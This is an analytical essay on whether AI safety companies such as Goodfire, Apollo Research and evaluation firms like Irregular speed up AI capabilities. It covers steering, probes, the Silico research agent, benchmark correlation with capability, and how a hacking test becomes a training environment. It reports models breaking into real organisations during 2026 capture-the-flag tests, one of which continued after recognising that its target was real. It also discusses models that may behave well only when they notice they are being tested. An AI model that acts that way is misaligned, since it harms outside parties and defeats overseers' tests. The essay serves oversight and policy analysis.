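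Goodfire has changed its approach as well. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam explained why weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish for customers of the old product. Models often arrange related concepts along a curve. The days of the week form a circle, for instance, and a straight push from Monday to Friday passes through the middle, where there is no day. Goodfire now tries to follow the curve, which Balsam said lets the company control properties such as the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein. He also called steering "cheating" because it changes one output at a time without fixing whatever went wrong in training.

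Most of the gains that Goodfire advertises come from probes, which are much older and simpler than sparse autoencoders. Probes signal when to stop reasoning, select which crystals to keep and flag DNA variants that look dangerous, and they supplied the rewards in the hallucination experiment. Only the Alzheimer's project depended heavily on a sparse autoencoder. A prompt couldn't have replaced it, because the researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for and nobody would have known to ask about fragment length.

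If steering changes a model less effectively than a prompt, it adds little to capabilities, but it also gives a safety team little control over a dangerous model. Critics therefore can't easily argue that Goodfire's tools barely work and also speed up AI, and defenders can't easily argue that the tools are powerful enough to prevent disasters but too weak to matter for capabilities. Still, a tool's effects on capabilities and safety don't have to be equal. A tool that is useless for improving a chatbot might still uncover a hidden flaw, and a tool that finds no flaws might do harm if it persuades a developer that the model has none.

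### Whose models get better

A better materials model or a classifier for DNA variants doesn't help anyone train a better chatbot, so anyone mainly worried about AI systems that can replace human researchers has little reason to object to either. But a model that designs better proteins might also help someone design a toxin. Balsam said he was "pretty worried" about biological risks, and that Goodfire's staff had built classifiers to detect dangerous uses of protein models.

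The techniques can be used more widely than the models. Goodfire thinks its method for materials, which uses a probe to grade work in progress, could work with any diffusion model. The hallucination experiment uses a probe in the same way. Early stopping already applies to general reasoning models, including some nearly as large as frontier models, and a developer could use the savings from it to train its next model.

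How much the developer gained from Goodfire depends on what its own staff would have done without it. Balsam said that nearly every frontier developer already uses probes to detect misuse, naming Anthropic and Google and noting OpenAI as a possible exception. These developers already know how to use probes, but they might still benefit from Goodfire's experience with very large models. Balsam claimed that few organisations besides Goodfire and Anthropic could run this kind of research on models with more than a trillion weights. But a large developer could presumably build the same ability if it really wanted to, so working with Goodfire mainly saves it time.

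### A rough estimate

A made-up example shows how these factors combine. Suppose a vendor finds a way to get 2% more out of the same computing power. Developers apply it to 10% of frontier compute, meaning all the computing power used to build and run the most capable models, and they get it half a year earlier than they would have without the vendor. The gain is then

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.001

or 0.1% of a year's frontier compute. That is roughly what all the frontier developers together use in nine hours.

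None of these three numbers comes from a measurement. Because they multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the one that matters most is the one that could plausibly vary most. The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two as they were:

| Number changed | Low case | Gain | High case | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain (2%) | 1% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.5% |
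| Share of frontier compute (10%) | 1% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Time saved (6 months) | 1 month | 0.02% | 2 years | 0.4% |

The share of compute makes the biggest difference over these ranges. One medium-sized customer might account for much less than 1% of frontier compute, while every developer could adopt a good method from a public paper. Balsam said Goodfire has published nearly all of its research. Publishing lets outsiders check the work and safety researchers use it for free, but it also means the company could affect capabilities far beyond its own customers.

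The time saved has a narrower range here, but it can also be zero. Early stopping is the clearest case. It could save a great deal of computing power, but a method that needs no training appeared almost a year before Goodfire's paper. Goodfire's version may be better, but only the improvement should count. For the materials and genetics work, the share of frontier compute is close to zero whatever the other numbers are.

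The gain is worth about four minutes of frontier compute if all three numbers take their low values, and 73 days if they all take their high values. Nothing Goodfire has published looks like the high case, which would need a 10% gain that every developer adopts and that nobody else would have found for two years.

### A tool that does the research

The estimate covers one discovery at a time, so it works badly for a product that helps customers make discoveries, such as Silico, which Goodfire now sells. Goodfire describes Silico as a workspace with an agent that "plans and runs experiments, returns results, and learns over time". A customer can ask the agent why a model made a prediction, or have it check the model for signs of poor training or look for ways to make the model learn more from less data. Goodfire advertises the benefit to capabilities, saying on its product page that the internals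 that make a model interpretable also "make it more capable".

Oliver Habryka's comment in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* offers a way to judge such a product, by asking whether it is a "leveraged bet" on very powerful AI or on AI-driven research. He thought the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno were good for the world, although they might attract investment to the industry. He also doubted that Elicit, an AI tool for researchers, was bringing powerful AI much closer.

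Goodfire's work on crystals and blood tests passes this test easily, but Silico doesn't. It is meant to speed up research on AI models, and Balsam called it a fairly general tool for machine-learning research. He wants researchers to do in days what used to take them months. In a one-day internal event, Goodfire's staff used Silico to build an audio model they considered the best of its size. They have also used it several times to remove half of a model's weights without reducing its performance. Among outside customers, the AI infrastructure company Baseten is using it to reduce the memory models need to run, and Prime Intellect is using it to automate post-training.

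Other projects are closer to safety research. The researcher Cameron Berg used Silico to test whether models notice when someone inserts a concept into their internal activity. Apparently the models don't notice the insertion, but can name the concept when asked. Goodfire's staff used the tool to train safeguards against hacking for Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model. The company also offers grants to safety researchers. Balsam said he especially wants to speed up alignment research, and Silico could help with that even if most customers use it for something else.

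Silico's effect on the pace of AI research is probably small so far. It runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which its users could already use as coding agents. Goodfire adds infrastructure for working with very large models, instructions written by experienced researchers, and an agent that can stay on task for a day or two. A subscription covers roughly five to ten independent experiments a week. The biggest developers have far more computing power than that and their own research tools, so Silico may do more for smaller companies. Balsam would like more people to be able to build advanced models, because he thinks too few companies control them now. Someone who fears a race between developers might worry about the same result.

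Balsam also addressed the most serious version of the worry, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. "We are not secretly doing RSI in the back room", he told The Cognitive Revolution. He said his ideal would be perhaps one more generation of models followed by a pause, and he has signed a letter calling for international cooperation to slow AI down. These statements are good evidence of what he wants, but they cover only Goodfire's own plans. A customer who uses Silico to automate post-training is still working on one part of RSI.

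Goodfire puts safeguards on Silico, including a model that reviews requests and monitors that read internal activity. These are meant to catch people with destructive aims, and wouldn't stop an ordinary company from making its training cheaper, which is a legitimate use of the product. If Silico's customers found ten separate improvements like the one in the estimate, each half a year early, the total would be about 1% of a year's frontier compute, and it would keep growing for as long as the tool helped people find new ones. Goodfire could make the product much easier to judge by publishing how many of Silico's experiments are meant to improve efficiency or performance and how many are meant to find dangerous behaviour.

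## How evaluation services can become capability work

Silico's customers set out to improve their models. An evaluation firm may only want to find out how dangerous a model is, but its results can also help improve the model. An accurate account of what a model can't yet do is useful to anyone who wants it to do more, which usually includes the developer who ordered the test.

### From a test to a training task

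Suppose a developer wants to know how well its new model can hack into computers without human help. It hires a firm that has written 200 capture-the-flag challenges. In this kind of challenge, the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag" (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A program compares the model's answer with the real flag and awards a point if they match. The model scores 60 out of 200.

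So far, this is ordinary safety work. The developer can use the score to decide what safeguards the model needs before release, and the model hasn't changed.

A manager then sets a goal of 100 points for the next version, perhaps because the developer wants to sell its model to security teams that look for flaws in their own systems. Engineers read the transcripts of the 140 failures, which record what the model did step by step. If half of the transcripts show the model repeating things it had already tried, the engineers know to work on how it keeps track of a long task, which they could only have guessed from the total score.

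The developer can also train on the challenges directly. The checking program already scores each attempt, so the developer can use the test as an RL environment, possibly without changing its code.

Some challenges are much more useful for this than others. If the model solves a challenge with probability *p*, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

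A model that solves a challenge 2% of the time will probably fail it in a test that allows one attempt. Over 64 attempts, however, the model has a 73% chance of solving it at least once, which gives the training program a success to reinforce. Training on a challenge that the model always or never solves doesn't improve it, because no attempt scores better than the others. A report that lists the model's success rate on each challenge therefore shows the developer which skills can be improved by training.

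Converting an evaluation into a training environment takes some work. A model that trains on only 200 challenges for long will start to memorise them, so the developer needs more. The environment also has to run cheaply many thousands of times, and its scoring must not reward shortcuts. Once the model has trained on the challenges, its score on them no longer measures its skill well, so the developer needs a new test. But for hacking or research skill, much of the difficulty is in writing realistic tasks that a program can score, and the evaluation firm has already done that.

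### What a vendor can hold back

An evaluation firm can make its work less useful for improving capabilities by limiting what it gives the developer. If it keeps the challenges private, the developer can't train a model on them. If it also withholds the transcripts and reports only a total score with a general description of the danger, the developer learns whether to add safeguards but not which weakness to fix.

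Withholding the scoring code from a developer does more to keep some tests from becoming RL environments than others. If a test only requires the model to find a flag, anyone can write a program that checks for it. For a research task, the scorer might have to rerun the model's experiment and decide whether the result holds up, and building that scorer could be most of the work of turning the task into an RL environment.

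These measures are easy to get around if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can record every challenge and everything the model does in response. The firm then has to rely on a contract that forbids training on those records, or run its own copy of the model, which requires the developer to trust the firm with the weights. The developer could also give the records to its safety staff and keep them from the people who train the model, but outsiders would find it hard to check that it had.

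### How many safety tests measure capability

When a developer trains a model towards a hacking test, the gain in capability is obvious. The gain is easier to miss when a test is labelled a safety test but mostly measures general ability, because the developer can then report a more capable model as a safer one. Ren and colleagues tried to measure how common such tests are.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to have an average of zero and the same spread. A method called principal component analysis finds the weights *w* for the 12 tests that separate the models most. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results *B*:

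capability score = *w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*₁₂

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, while the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

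ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only because two neighbours have swapped places, ρ is 0.9. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1.

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. The capability tests in the study had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. They also reversed some scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

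| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing models that know more than people do | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
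| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not seeking power in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, but that share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA is on the list because some safety researchers use it to study how to supervise very capable models. But Goodfire used it as an ordinary science exam in its early-stopping experiment, and GPQA's high correlation with general capability is unsurprising.

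TruthfulQA is a better example, because researchers often use it to study truthfulness and deception. A developer can expect to get a higher TruthfulQA score just by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on one part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety measure. Scores on that part have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and BBQ's designers included it only for comparison with the part that tests for bias.

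### What a high correlation proves

A high correlation means that more capable models tend to do better on a benchmark, but the benchmark may still measure something important. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions may cause less harm, even if it improved only because it got larger. Ren and colleagues conclude from this that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve.

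A correlation across different models also doesn't show what happens when someone changes a single model. The Brier score, a common way of grading probability estimates, is an example. For a yes-or-no prediction, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It is the sum of a penalty for miscalibration, meaning the wrong level of confidence, and a penalty for uncertainty. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.24 and the second gets 0.09, where lower is better. Across the chat models in the study, Brier results had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Yet if a researcher adjusts one model's confidence without changing its answers, any improvement in its Brier score comes from better calibration.

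Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will use such benchmarks only in this careful way, because earlier researchers moved away from measures that controlled for capability. They recommend designing benchmarks to control for capability, and want anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

A low correlation isn't proof of quality either. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

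An evaluation firm also can't use the correlation to judge how much harm its test could do as a training task. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer, and models get a higher safety score the fewer they answer correctly. Ren and colleagues reasonably say it is poorly suited to safety-washing, because capability gains lower the score. But a developer that rewarded its model for correct answers would be teaching it the dangerous material. The same is true of the hacking test in the earlier example. The tests that are hardest to use for safety-washing can therefore be among the most harmful to turn into RL environments.

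Later studies have found that the benchmarks that don't track capability also often disagree with one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from Ren and colleagues for nine benchmarks that seemed resistant to safety-washing. Most had low correlations with one another, apart from the three jailbreak tests. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks measure different things, such as flattery and calibration. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and made a fairer comparison between those that share a label. Benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but those labelled as measuring refusal or bias often gave unrelated or even opposite rankings. The researchers caution that a concept such as bias may have several separate parts, so the disagreement doesn't prove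 that the benchmarks are badly designed.

The study closest to what evaluation firms sell is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for the safety of agents. The three benchmarks with the broadest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. After adjusting for general knowledge, the researchers found no link between any of these three safety scores and how well the models completed ordinary tasks. This is some evidence that agent-safety tests don't just measure capability, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest link. Small samples can also produce false links. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02.

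The same study found that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69 on one of the benchmarks, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. A customer that buys a single safety score needs to know what produced it, because a different model might have done better on another firm's test.

### Two ways to use a test in training

Mechanize openly sells training tasks of the kind an evaluation firm might supply by accident. People from the research institute Epoch AI founded the company in 2025. It builds simulated jobs in which a model might debug an application or add a feature to it, and AI developers use the model's grades as rewards in training. Mechanize is starting with software engineering, but its long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the economy".

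Mechanize's job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, shows how similar its business is to evaluation. Each task consists of a prompt, an environment and an automatic grader, like a capture-the-flag challenge. Staff run the leading models on each task, analyse why they fail and revise the task. Developers use the finished environments to train and evaluate their coding models, and Mechanize describes its purpose as exposing failures and helping models improve. An evaluation firm could describe its daily work in almost the same way. The main difference is that Mechanize intends the improvement and does not present its work as safety work.

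In August 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Google Eyes $1.5B Investment In AI Coding Startup*, citing Business Insider, reported that Google was in talks to license Mechanize's technology and hire key employees in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, to strengthen both its evaluation and its development of models. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* reported on 12 September 2026 that Google had completed the deal and that co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August. An evaluation firm would have most of the skills it needed to move into RL environments, and Hobbhahn lists this move among the risks in *The case for AGI safety products*.

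But developers can also use evaluations to make a model safer. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a form of training reduced covert behaviour, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for. If the training works, the model becomes more trustworthy without necessarily becoming better at anything else.

A model may behave well in a test because it notices that it is being tested. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model acts covertly in 10% of tests before training and 1% afterwards. The training may have removed nine-tenths of the behaviour. Or the model may have learned to recognise 90% of the tests and behave perfectly in those, while still acting covertly 10% of the time whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. The test results would be the same in both cases. Tests of hacking skill have less of this problem, because a model can't solve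 a challenge just by recognising the test, though it could still fail on purpose.

### When the tests reached real companies

In 2026, models from four developers broke into the systems of outside organisations during hacking tests run by Irregular. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the test environment connected to the internet. This harm is unrelated to capability spillover, and the affected organisations had never agreed to take part.

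Anthropic, not Irregular, found the problem. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the separate escape in which its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic responded by searching the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic, six of them led to break-ins at three organisations. In the worst case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

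A developer that had bought only the final scores couldn't have done this search, so an evaluation firm that withholds transcripts to limit spillover may also hide its own mistakes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* suggests that firms and their customers should agree on rules for sharing transcripts before anything goes wrong.

Irregular's other customers learned of the problem quickly, but public disclosure was spread over seven weeks. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had contacted the firm. Anthropic disclosed its incident publicly on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Meta's was public by 7 August, but Google's did not become public until 18 September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that these announcements made it look as if four developers had lost control of their models,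 when the main failure was at one supplier.

Irregular likewise attributes the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name without realising that it matched a real web address, and several customers' models attacked the real site. But Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the name explains only one of them. All three had the internet connection in common. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that Irregular hadn't given the total number of incidents. Adding up the developers' figures wouldn't give the total either, because some developers may have counted the same site.

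The incidents also showed how the models behaved when their targets were real, which no responsible tester could have set out to measure. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased Anthropic model broke into its target, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Google told reporters that its model had stopped in all three of its cases, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

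Anthropic thinks this may mean newer models respond better, but it warns against concluding much from a few runs under different conditions. Irregular doesn't think the incident involving the real web address shows anything notable about a particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was so poorly protected. That is a good argument about capabilities, but poor protection doesn't explain why one model carried on after recognising a real target and another stopped. Anthropic plans to train its models more on the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 showed. As in the hacking example, a failed test leads to a training task, but here the model is supposed to learn restraint.

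Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a research group that ran 1,000 tests would have had a 4% chance of seeing even one case, which supports the defenders' argument that commercial scale reveals rare failures. Running so many tests also made it more likely that a faulty environment would hurt someone.

Commercial pressure may have contributed to the fault, but this is harder to establish. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, had a similar incident in a test that began on 25 July. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and some took unauthorised actions on outside systems. OpenAI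 counts 19 such events, two involving its own model.

The institute's monitoring caught the activity after three days, whereas Anthropic's earliest incident in Irregular's environment dated from April and nobody noticed it until July. One case of each kind is too little to show that public testers are more careful. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests because of its mistake and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring.

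Irregular responded by cutting off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline during a test was a matter of "basic control measures". Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson was more sympathetic to his competitor and suspected that testers need new best practices. Offline tests are less realistic because real attackers use the internet, so a model that looks harmless offline might be more dangerous after release.

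*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, suggests an easier protection. Contracts for security tests usually specify which systems the tester may attack, but they assume that the test environment works as both sides believe. The commentary proposes that customers be able to find out months later whether their own tests ran on a configuration that turned out to be faulty. The testing firm would therefore have to record the configuration behind every run. This record would be far less useful for training a model than the challenges or transcripts, so even a firm that worries about spillover could share it.

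## Who pays, and whether revenue pulls companies away from safety

Goodfire charges for its help in two ways. Large customers can hire its researchers to work on a particular model, in deals that "start in the seven figure range", as Dan Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution soon after the February 2026 funding round. Smaller customers can subscribe to Silico, the research agent, which launched at $1,000 a month per seat, according to The Cognitive Revolution. At that price, Goodfire would have to sell about 83 annual subscriptions to match one million-dollar deal.

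Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire wasn't making significant money from the subscription at $1,000, because an agent that works on one question for a day or two uses a lot of computing. He hoped to lower the price as the agents became cheaper to run. Subscribers get a weekly pool of credits to spend on the agent or on rented processors, and they can connect their own processors without paying Goodfire for them. The $1,000 price may already be out of date. When *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) appeared on Goodfire's website in November, the company no longer listed Silico or a pricing page in the site's menu, and invited customers to talk to the team.

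In its February announcement, Goodfire named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente as partners. Early users of its older platform, Ember, included Apollo Research, the Japanese internet company Rakuten and the red-teaming company Haize Labs. Balsam also mentioned customers in financial services and government. But a well-known partner may pay little or nothing. The Arc Institute, for example, is a non-profit that worked with Goodfire on the DNA model Evo 2, and Goodfire hasn't said whether either paid the other.

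In the large engagements, Balsam said, Goodfire's researchers help a customer understand its model, train the model for the customer's purposes and add monitors that run while it is in use. At the time, he said, much of the training used traditional techniques, which Goodfire hoped to replace with intentional design. Some customers were therefore paying an interpretability company partly for work that an ordinary AI consultancy could have done.

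Goodfire hasn't published its revenue, its number of paying customers or, most importantly, how much of its revenue comes from each use. Even full accounts might not settle the matter. For example, a hospital might pay $1.5 million for work on a model that reads chest scans. Goodfire's researchers might spend half their time discovering that the model relies on the make of the scanner instead of the patient's lungs, and the other half retraining it. An accountant could classify the whole contract as performance work, since the hospital ends up with a more accurate model, or could classify the first half as a safety audit. A clearer sign would be whether customers keep paying for a monitor after the training work ends.

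### How a safety company drifts

Marius Hobbhahn calls the main danger "getting pulled sideways". In *The case for AGI safety products*, he describes three ways it could happen.

A company might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers. The developers also want capability evaluations and RL environments, and will pay more for them. The company's staff already have most of the skills, so it can take on this work without changing much.

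A company that sells safety monitors could find that they also measure how well an agent works. For example, a monitor that records every action of a coding agent to catch sabotage would also show where the agent wastes time. Sabotage is rare, but a customer may value the information about wasted time every day. The company would then have good reason to assign its next engineer to efficiency reports rather than sabotage detection.

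A company that builds tools for frontier developers might find too few customers. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, the company would earn $10 million. Goodfire's valuation of $1.25 billion is 125 times that, and investors in a company valued that highly would expect it to find other customers. Hobbhahn worries that it would then build products for ordinary businesses with no clear argument that the lessons transfer to dangerous AI.

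Hobbhahn also warns about motivated reasoning, which he says concerns him personally. For almost every decision that trades safety for profit, someone can argue that it will help safety in the long run. For example, selling RL environments might increase the safety budget, and building monitors for everyday failures might teach the company to build better monitors for dangerous ones. He thinks both arguments can be true, but that it's very hard to tell when they are.

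Staff numbers illustrate one reason it is hard to tell whether revenue pulls a company away from safety. Suppose a company has 20 staff, ten of whom work on safety. It starts selling RL environments, grows to 60 staff and now has 12 people on safety. Its founders can truthfully say that the new business paid for more safety work, but critics can point out that the share of staff working on safety fell from half to a fifth. The founders have the better argument if the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt, but the critics' complaint is stronger if it could have stayed at 20 people.

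Hobbhahn expects founders who care about extreme risks to resist these pressures better than founders who only want profit. That is plausible when they can see the trade-off clearly. Caring about extreme risks helps less against motivated reasoning, because people who joined a company to prevent a disaster have a strong motive to believe that its product will prevent one.

### How Goodfire's description of itself has changed

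As a partial test, the table compares five of Goodfire's public statements: Deng's seed announcement, the Ember launch announcement, the 2025 funding announcement carried by SVDaily, the 2026 funding announcement, and the Silico product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*.

| Date | Statement | Safety aim | What customers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed funding | "Mitigate catastrophic risks" | Debugging, precise edits, less retraining |
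| December 2024 | Ember launch | Faster alignment research | Resistance to jailbreaks, better scores on safety benchmarks, scientific knowledge |
| April 2025 | Series A funding | "Safe and powerful" models | Control of behaviour, better performance, scientific knowledge |
| February 2026 | Series B funding | Alignment, with a section to itself | Custom models, monitors, scientific discoveries |
| May 2026 | Silico product page | None mentioned | Debugging, stronger predictions, learning from less data |

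From the start, Goodfire aimed to sell better products as well as improve safety. In the announcement that mentioned catastrophic risks, Deng also cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. Those leaders were presumably worried about angry customers and lost money.

The launch of Ember was the most safety-focused of the five. Goodfire invited researchers to use the platform to speed up alignment research, and said that preventing jailbreaks was one of the uses it was most excited about. Its method detected internal activity typical of a jailbreak, then turned up the model's feature for refusing requests. Goodfire reported that this made the model much harder to jailbreak without affecting its performance, speed or cost. But Goodfire also showed how to use three features to classify financial news as good or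 bad, with 75% accuracy. In April 2025, Goodfire added a note that Ember had become a general-purpose platform.

On its Silico page, Goodfire offers health checks that look for signs of poor training, and says the internals that make a model interpretable also "make it more capable". The page doesn't mention safety or alignment. On its home page that month, *Understand and debug your AI model*, Goodfire also led with debugging and promised to turn AI training from alchemy into "precision engineering".

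Some of the difference comes from the audience, since a company tells investors and recruits why it exists and tells customers what they will get for their money. The fairest comparison is between statements of the same kind, such as the launch announcements for Ember and Silico. These show a clear move away from safety, although Goodfire wrote the Ember post partly for researchers.

Goodfire's description of its purpose changed less. In 2025 it wrote that AI could do "devastating harm" and that its goal was "a safe transition into a post-AGI world". By May 2026, it described its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI". The later text no longer includes the warning or mentions that Goodfire is a public benefit corporation. The Cognitive Revolution still referred to the company's public benefit charter when Silico launched, so the omission doesn't mean that Goodfire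 gave up that legal status.

Goodfire's research has only partly followed its product advertising. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) presents probes that detect when a model is earning reward by cheating. Developers would want such probes for commercial reasons, since a coding agent that cheats on its tests writes bad software, but reward hacking is also one of the failures that safety researchers most want to detect. The paper on neurons by Tigges and colleagues is basic research into how to interpret a model and has no obvious buyer.

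Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the vast majority of Goodfire's research goes into breaking models into parts people can understand, and only a small amount into steering training. He expected the share for training to grow. If his account is right, the critics' description of Goodfire fits what the company plans to do better than what it does now. But outsiders can't check the split, and understanding a model is also the first step towards improving it.

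Of Hobbhahn's three patterns, Goodfire's case is closest to the monitor that becomes a tool for improving performance. His worry about a retreat from frontier developers fits less well. By September 2026 Goodfire had moved further into ordinary business, advertising versions of Silico for the life sciences, robotics and vision. But two months later it agreed to put researchers inside OpenAI, so it was also doing more for a frontier developer.

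### The company's answer

Balsam accepts that Goodfire wants to control what models learn, and argues that alignment depends on it. "I think we have to grab the steering wheel", he told The Cognitive Revolution. He doesn't think anyone has a good plan for aligning AI without intervening in training.

Balsam thinks monitoring might be enough for models whose weights are frozen before release, as they usually are today. Auditors can study the frozen model, learn the internal signs of its worst behaviors and set up monitors to catch them. But many developers want models that keep learning while in use, and a monitor's test results may no longer apply once the weights change. Balsam argues that controlling what such a model learns is then the only reliable protection.

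This is a good reason for someone to study training. Goodfire has also worked on a fairly cautious form of it, called predictive data debugging. Before training begins, its researchers run a customer's training examples through the model and look for active concepts that the customer didn't mean to change. They can then trace each concept to the examples that activated it. A company that wanted a more helpful chatbot could use this to find that its examples would also teach flattery.

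This defence is weaker when the same control is sold for any purpose a customer likes. Someone who uses Silico to train a robot on half the data may learn nothing about deception. Goodfire must also claim that practice on ordinary problems will teach it how to control dangerous ones. Hobbhahn's whole argument depends on the same transfer. Balsam doesn't think today's methods are ready for properties such as deception, so the commercial uses have arrived well before the safety use meant to justify them.

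Balsam denies that Goodfire is secretly working on self-improving AI, but this addresses a rumour more than the main criticism, which rests on performance gains that Goodfire openly advertises. He also says the company has published "nearly all" of its research, which allows for exceptions. When The Cognitive Revolution interviewed him and Tom McGrath earlier in the year, the methods they were withholding were for shaping training, the area that worries critics. Goodfire seems to have published some of that work since, including the paper on debugging data.

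### Apollo's move into products, and what a takeover could do

Apollo Research began by studying the risk that a model might secretly pursue its own aims, a narrower subject than Goodfire's. In January 2026 Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo was "now also building" tools to monitor and control coding agents, in addition to its research. The resulting product, Watcher, checks for failures that would worry any business that lets an agent run code.

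The new product is close to Apollo's original subject, since an agent with secret aims would also have to act through code. But many customers will mainly want protection from agents that make careless mistakes. If Apollo began to sell reports on which agents finish their tasks fastest, it would be taking one of the routes its chief executive described. Researchers could check whether Apollo is drifting away from safety by watching for such reports, or for a fall in its published work on scheming.

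A takeover could change a safety company's direction much faster than a search for customers would. A frontier developer that bought one could keep the company's researchers on problems with no market, because it wouldn't need them to earn revenue. It could also stop selling the company's tools to rivals, or prevent the researchers from publishing an embarrassing result. A computer security firm that bought one would have less reason to suppress results about AI developers, but it would probably keep only the products its existing customers wanted, such as filters for leaked data.

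OpenAI's talks with Goodfire ended without a deal, so we can't tell which would have happened. But a deal could have affected Goodfire's other customers. Silico runs on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an OpenAI subsidiary might have struggled to stay on good terms with both companies. Because Goodfire sells to several developers, it keeps some ability to disagree with any one of them.

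### What holds a company to its purpose

Public benefit status lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but outsiders can do little to make them do so. Delaware, where most venture-backed US companies incorporate, lets only shareholders sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. In a private company, those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the stock. Directors who honestly weigh the purpose and still choose the more profitable product have usually met their duty. The company must report to its shareholders on the purpose at least every two years, but it needn't publish the report. The people who can sue are therefore mainly founders and investors, who also gain most from a profitable change of direction.

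Apollo's reserved board seat is somewhat stronger because the director who holds it may openly argue for the mission, but that director has one of three votes and can be outvoted.

Goodfire decides for itself what to publish. McGrath explained that if researchers publish every step of a promising method except the last, and the last step turns out to be dangerous, they can't take back the earlier ones. He also acknowledged commercial reasons for secrecy. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders can't tell which one applies to a particular unpublished result. Balsam said that if Goodfire ever solved alignment, it would share the solution rather than keep it for profit, but he described nothing that would bind the company to do so.

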